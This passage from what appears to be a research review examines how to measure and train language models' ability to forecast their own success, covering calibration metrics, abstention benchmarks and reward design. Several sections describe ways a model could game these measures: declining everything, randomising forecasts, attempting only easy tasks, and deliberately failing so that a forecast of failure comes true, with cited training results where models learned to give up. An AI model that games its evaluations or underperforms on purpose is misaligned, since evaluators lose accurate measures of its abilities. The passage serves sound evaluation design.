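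For other measures, the highest achievable score can be less than 1. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. Even if GPT-5 predicted its exact chance of success on every task, its AUROC would be 0.94 and its skill score only 0.67, because the result of a single run on a mixed task is unpredictable. A model with a skill score of 0.65 would therefore have almost no room to improve, even though the score looks mediocre. Evaluators can estimate the highest achievable score by running each task several times.

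Models may already be close to the maximum score on one measure. *Does Your LLM Know When It's About to Be Wrong?* reports that the strongest model it tested fell for only about two of 400 multiple-choice traps. The same model's confidence in its free-form answers had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. The post is weak evidence because it promotes its makers' own add-on for models, but it illustrates how a model can get a near-perfect score on one test of self-judgement and fail another.

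### Comparing models from different years

If the tasks stay the same, a model's self-forecasts can seem to improve because the model has got better at the tasks. For example, a model that always forecasts an 80% chance of success becomes less overconfident as its success rate rises towards 80%. This could explain some of the fall in overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found among Claude models, but probably not all of it, since the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The rise in the Claude models' AUROCs may also partly reflect tasks becoming easier for them.

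Harder tasks can instead shift models toward overestimating themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared models' ratings of their own ability with their accuracy on a standard set of questions and a hard one. All 12 models overestimated themselves more, or underestimated themselves less, on the hard set.

| Rating of own ability minus accuracy, in points | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
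| GPT | 0 | 43 |
| Claude | −8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 10 | 33 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 37 |
| Average of all 12 models | 14 | 39 |

The GPT model would appear almost perfectly calibrated on the standard set and very overconfident on the hard one. The difference isn't always so large. In the study by Suvarna and colleagues, overconfidence differed by only two or three points between the two sets of terminal tasks, though the harder set may not have been much harder. An evaluator who replaced an old set with a harder one could still mistake the change of tasks for a decline in the model's self-knowledge.

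Changing the budget causes a similar problem. In one of Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's tests, Kimi K2.5, without extended reasoning, planned for the same problems under three budgets. When its allocations were binding, its efficiency was 0.15 with a quarter of the tokens it had originally used, −0.25 with half and −1.42 with three-quarters. A larger budget brings random plans closer to the oracle, which magnifies every shortfall, so efficiency can fall even though more tokens should make planning easier.

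The usual remedy in educational testing is to include some of the same tasks, called anchors, in both the old test and the new one. If a newer model does better on the anchors, the evaluator can estimate how much harder the new tasks are and place both sets on one scale. *The NCRI domains* describes a benchmark of reasoning that uses such a scale. It sorts generated problems into 76 levels of difficulty and fits them with the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability, *θ*, and a task's difficulty, *d*:

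chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(*d* − *θ*))

(NCRI also allows for lucky guesses.) Two models can then get comparable scores even if most of their tasks were different.

Anchors are harder to find for self-forecasts, because both models need a useful base rate on the same tasks. Suppose an old model solves half of a set of tasks and a new one solves 95% of them. Under the Rasch model, tasks of the right intermediate difficulty would give the old model a base rate of 19% and the new one 81%. For both, *b*(1 − *b*) would be 0.15, which is enough to compare their forecasts. If the gap in ability were twice as large, the best anchors would give base rates of 5% and 95%, and *b*(1 − *b*) would be below 0.05 for both. Evaluators would then have to compare each generation with the next, and the errors in these comparisons would add up.

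Testing an old model on the new tasks is simpler, as long as its developer still offers it. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 on both versions of AA-Omniscience, and the model's net scores differed by only three points. Changing the questions therefore seems to make little difference, at least for a model like Fable, and is unlikely to explain the large rise in the best score since late 2025. No study described here has tested how well several generations of models forecast their own success on both old and new tasks.

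## Can a model raise its score without knowing itself better?

On some benchmarks, a model that declines every question can outscore one that makes a serious attempt. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on AbstentionBench, and their figures imply that about 47% of the questions were unanswerable. Their main score was F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that declined everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 47%, for an F1 of 64. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 61 after standard maths training.

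A benchmark can guard against this by reporting coverage and penalising a model for withholding right answers. Suppose a right answer and a rightly declined question each earn a point. Declining everything then earns 47 points per 100 questions. The same 14-billion-parameter model, trained with Li and colleagues' method, would earn about 70, because it answered 85% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 52% of the others. A version they trained directly on examples of declining had a higher F1 than the version trained with their method, but it answered only 77% of the answerable questions correctly.

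Another easy strategy is to forecast the base rate for every task, as model A did in the earlier example with ten tasks. On Meta-HCH-Bench, this would have beaten three of the six models at forecasting how close their answers would come to the best one. The strategy can be detected because it gives a resolution of zero. Masson and Hill report a resolution of 0.12 for Claude Sonnet on these forecasts, 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00 for its smaller version.

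A model can raise its resolution by varying its forecasts at random. If every forecast is slightly different, such as 0.401 for one task and 0.402 for the next, each task forms its own group, and resolution reaches its maximum although the forecasts contain no information. Models can easily learn to vary their forecasts. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, added a little noise to the confidence values they used for training. On trivia questions, GPT-4.1 mini then gave 81 different values instead of 12, but across their test sets the noise made almost no difference to its AUROC. Evaluators should therefore put forecasts into a few bins before calculating resolution, and report the skill score too.

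A model can also attempt only easy tasks. If it can solve 50 tasks out of 100 and attempts only the ten easiest, all its answers are right, but it scores 20% of what an oracle would. Masson and Hill present this comparison with the model's own ceiling as a defence against uniform pessimism, but it works only if the model tried its best when the evaluator recorded what it could do. If the model solved only the ten easiest tasks then, the oracle's total would fall to ten and the same plan would get full marks.

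### Forecasts that the model can make true

A model can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by predicting failure on every task and then not trying. Its forecasts are honest, since it does fail. A model that tries, has a 50% chance of success on each task and predicts 50% gets a worse score of 0.25.

The argument that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't change the chance of success. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that can change the outcome. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run will match the forecast. All three forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier score is 0.09 for 10% or 90% and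 0.24 for 60%, so the AI does better by making the outcome more certain.

They also prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast with the best expected score is inaccurate in some situations. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise found that these rules don't deter manipulation. A model forecasting its own work has more control over the outcome than the newspaper's AI, because it can guarantee that it fails.

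### How large must the task reward be?

One defence is to score the forecast and the task together. Suppose success earns *V* points and the evaluator deducts the squared forecast error multiplied by *k*. If a model has a chance *q* of succeeding when it tries, and forecasts *q* honestly, its expected reward is

*Vq* − *kq*(1 − *q*)

Predicting failure and not trying earns 0. Honest effort therefore pays only if

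*V* > *k*(1 − *q*)

The table shows the expected reward for honest effort when *k* is 1:

| Chance of success | *V* = 0 | *V* = 0.5 | *V* = 1 | *V* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

If the task reward *V* is at least as large as *k*, honest effort scores higher on average than giving up whenever the chance of success *q* is above zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved this for *V* = *k* = 1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. With those values, trying a hard task with a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 more than giving up, so even a small deduction for effort could outweigh the gain. If trying reduces the score by *e* points, *V* has to exceed *k*(1 − *q*) + *e*/*q*. For *k* = 1, *e* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.1, *V* has to exceed 1.4.

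The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no safe task reward, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of success would need a task reward of about 1.4 to make honest effort worthwhile, and one with a 1% chance would need 5.6.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn to exploit bad rewards. They trained a small Qwen model with several combinations of task reward and Brier penalty. One test used questions that require combining facts from several sources, with two of the sources removed at random. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

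| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (*V* = 1, *k* = 0) | 63 | 43 | 21 |
| Equal weights (*V* = 1, *k* = 1) | 63 | 42 | 20 |
| Double penalty (*V* = 1, *k* = 2) | 53 | 23 | 10 |
| Brier score only (*V* = 0, *k* = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the double penalty, a model scores better on average by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 50%, and accuracy did fall most sharply on the hard questions. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Declining can be appropriate, because a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would also want the model to decline below 50%. But on one set of maths problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero, although the model trained with equal weights solved between 38% and 51% of them. On another set it had hardly any effect, even on problems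 that the model usually failed, so the incentive alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

A model that has learned to fail on purpose might also do so when tested, though Tan and colleagues showed this behaviour only as a result of training.

Another drawback of using a combined score to measure self-knowledge is that it can improve when the model only gets better at the tasks. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found this with a different combined score, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage. Training for accuracy improved this score in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, and in many of those AUROC got worse. Evaluators who use a combined score should therefore also report its parts.

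### Testing the forecast on separate runs

The other defence is to ask for the forecast in one session and run the task in separate sessions without access to it, so the model can't predict failure and then deliberately fail to make the forecast correct. If the model succeeds in four of ten runs, a forecast of 0 gets a Brier score of 0.4, while an honest forecast of 0.4 gets a better score of 0.24.

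The model could still follow a fixed policy of predicting failure in one session and failing in all the others. The evaluator should score the separate runs on success alone, so that the model gains nothing by failing. Separating the scoring of predictions from the scoring of answers also works in training. Steyvers and colleagues had each model answer every training question several times. They calculated a confidence value from how consistent the answers were and how often that level of consistency meant a right answer, then trained the model to state that value. Because they fixed these values before the training began, the model couldn't earn a better score by failing. Its accuracy hardly changed.

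*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests another approach, in which the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each condition that might hold. A model could then forecast its success both with and without effort. But if it chose not to try, only its forecast of failure without effort would count, and that forecast would be perfect. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to control whether the model tries.

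Separate runs are the better defence for a benchmark because they measure self-knowledge apart from ability and don't require anyone to choose *V*. They cost more and suit tasks that an evaluator can repeat. A combined reward is more practical for training, or when an agent has only one chance at a task.

### Does training for calibration carry over?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the equal-weight reward, on a question set similar to Tan and colleagues', and compared it with the same model rewarded only for success. They also tested both on six other datasets, including trivia, maths and science.

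| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions, success only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Trained questions, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| New datasets, success only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| New datasets, combined reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Much of the improvement on the trained questions required no self-knowledge. If the model had always forecast its 63% success rate, its Brier score would have been 0.23, which is about 85% of the way from 0.37 to 0.21. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge, because a constant forecast can't produce it, and it carried over almost fully to the new datasets. Calibration carried over less well, with an error of 0.21 on the new datasets compared with 0.03 on the trained questions. When the researchers trained on maths instead, AUROC on other subjects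 was only 0.60, compared with 0.52 for training on success alone.

*ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) also use versions of the Brier score in training. Steyvers and colleagues didn't use a scoring rule as a reward, but they tested more directly whether the gains depend on the format of the question. They trained GPT-4.1 mini either to state its confidence in an answer, to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, or to do both. The table shows the AUROC of its stated confidence on subjects outside the training:

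| | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to state confidence raised AUROC by an average of 0.05 in new subjects, compared with 0.17 in the subjects it covered. Calibration in new subjects improved slightly overall but got worse on the misconceptions. Training on comparisons didn't improve stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also report that training to state confidence brought no reliable gain in comparisons, although the model trained this way chose the right question more often in medicine and law. They conclude that the model learned two separate routines instead of one general sense of its own uncertainty. Training on both helped GPT-4.1 mini in both formats,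 but it left Llama 3.1 70B worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

### Cognitive Pairwise Training

In June 2026, Li and colleagues published a method that trains models to compare solutions to maths problems. The idea is that a model that has learned to recognise unsound reasoning will notice it in its own work. The method doesn't train models to decline or to state their confidence. Qwen models of three sizes first wrote solutions to 8,556 problems. A much larger model then compared pairs of solutions to the same problem and judged which was more trustworthy, or whether both were good or both bad. It judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept the pair only if at least five judgements agreed. They trained models on about 70,000 of these comparisons, followed by ordinary maths examples and reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers.

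The table shows results for this procedure with and without the comparisons, on AbstentionBench questions with no instruction about declining. Here, *d*′ measures how well a model separates unanswerable from answerable questions. The *d*′ values and the rates of wrongly declined questions are calculated from the published precision, recall and abstention rates.

| | Recall, standard | Recall, pairwise | Wrongly declined, standard | Wrongly declined, pairwise | *d*′, standard | *d*′, pairwise |
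|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 45.2% | 51.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.3% | 52.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.2% | 49.9% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% | 42.6% | 4.1% | 7.2% | 1.23 | 1.28 |

Pairwise training raised recall for all four models, and their maths scores improved slightly too. Reinforcement learning lowered the Llama model's recall by 17 points when it followed standard training, but by only 7 points when it followed pairwise training.

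Li and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adding maths solutions to the standard procedure's training data, so that both procedures had the same number of examples. The standard procedure's *d*′ was then 1.78, 1.69, 1.68 and 1.36, in the order of the table. Pairwise training was at most 0.06 better for the Qwen models and was worse for Llama. Most of its earlier gain over the standard procedure may have come from more training.

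The gains also carried over only partly to a test where the model had to answer from retrieved documents. When the documents disagreed and no answer was justified, the 4B model declined correctly 35% of the time, compared with 32% after standard training. The untrained model did so 42% of the time, but it did worse on questions that had an answer.

### Telling self-knowledge from caution

Suppose a model declines 40% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.03. After training, it declines 60% of the questions it would get wrong. If it also declines 22% of those it would get right, *d*′ hasn't changed and the model has only become more cautious. If it still declines 10% of them, *d*′ has risen to 1.53 and the model has become better at choosing what to decline. Calibration error can't distinguish these two cases, as *LLMs as Signal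 Detectors* (2026) points out.

The same reasoning helps to interpret the pairwise results. If *d*′ had stayed at 1.75 for the 14B model, the small rise in wrongly declined questions would have gone with a recall of about 48%. Roughly half of its improvement therefore came from greater readiness to decline. For the Llama model, greater readiness accounts for about 10 of the 12 points. The 8B model wrongly declined fewer questions than before, so its whole gain came from better discrimination. (These estimates assume two bell curves of equal width.)

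A good score in a new domain may still come from a habit of caution, because such habits also carry over between domains. In *Sensitivity or Criterion*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to act, such as whether to use a humidifier in a room that is too dry or too damp. They altered models' activations to make them readier to act, then trained the original models to imitate the altered versions. The trained models were also readier to act on six other benchmarks, but their ability to tell when action was warranted did not change significantly. Accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious and fell for those that had been too ready to act. Training on the right answers did improve models' ability to tell when to act. A developer who only wants more caution can get it without retraining by using an outside rule like the one Wang tested.

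A higher *d*′ still doesn't establish self-knowledge, since the model may have learned what is hard for models in general. An evaluator could test this by teaching the model a random half of a set of obscure facts, then asking how likely it is to correctly answer a question about each fact in the full set. A model that was cautious, or that judged only how obscure each fact was, would give low forecasts for both halves. A model that knows its own limits should raise its forecasts only for the facts it has learned.
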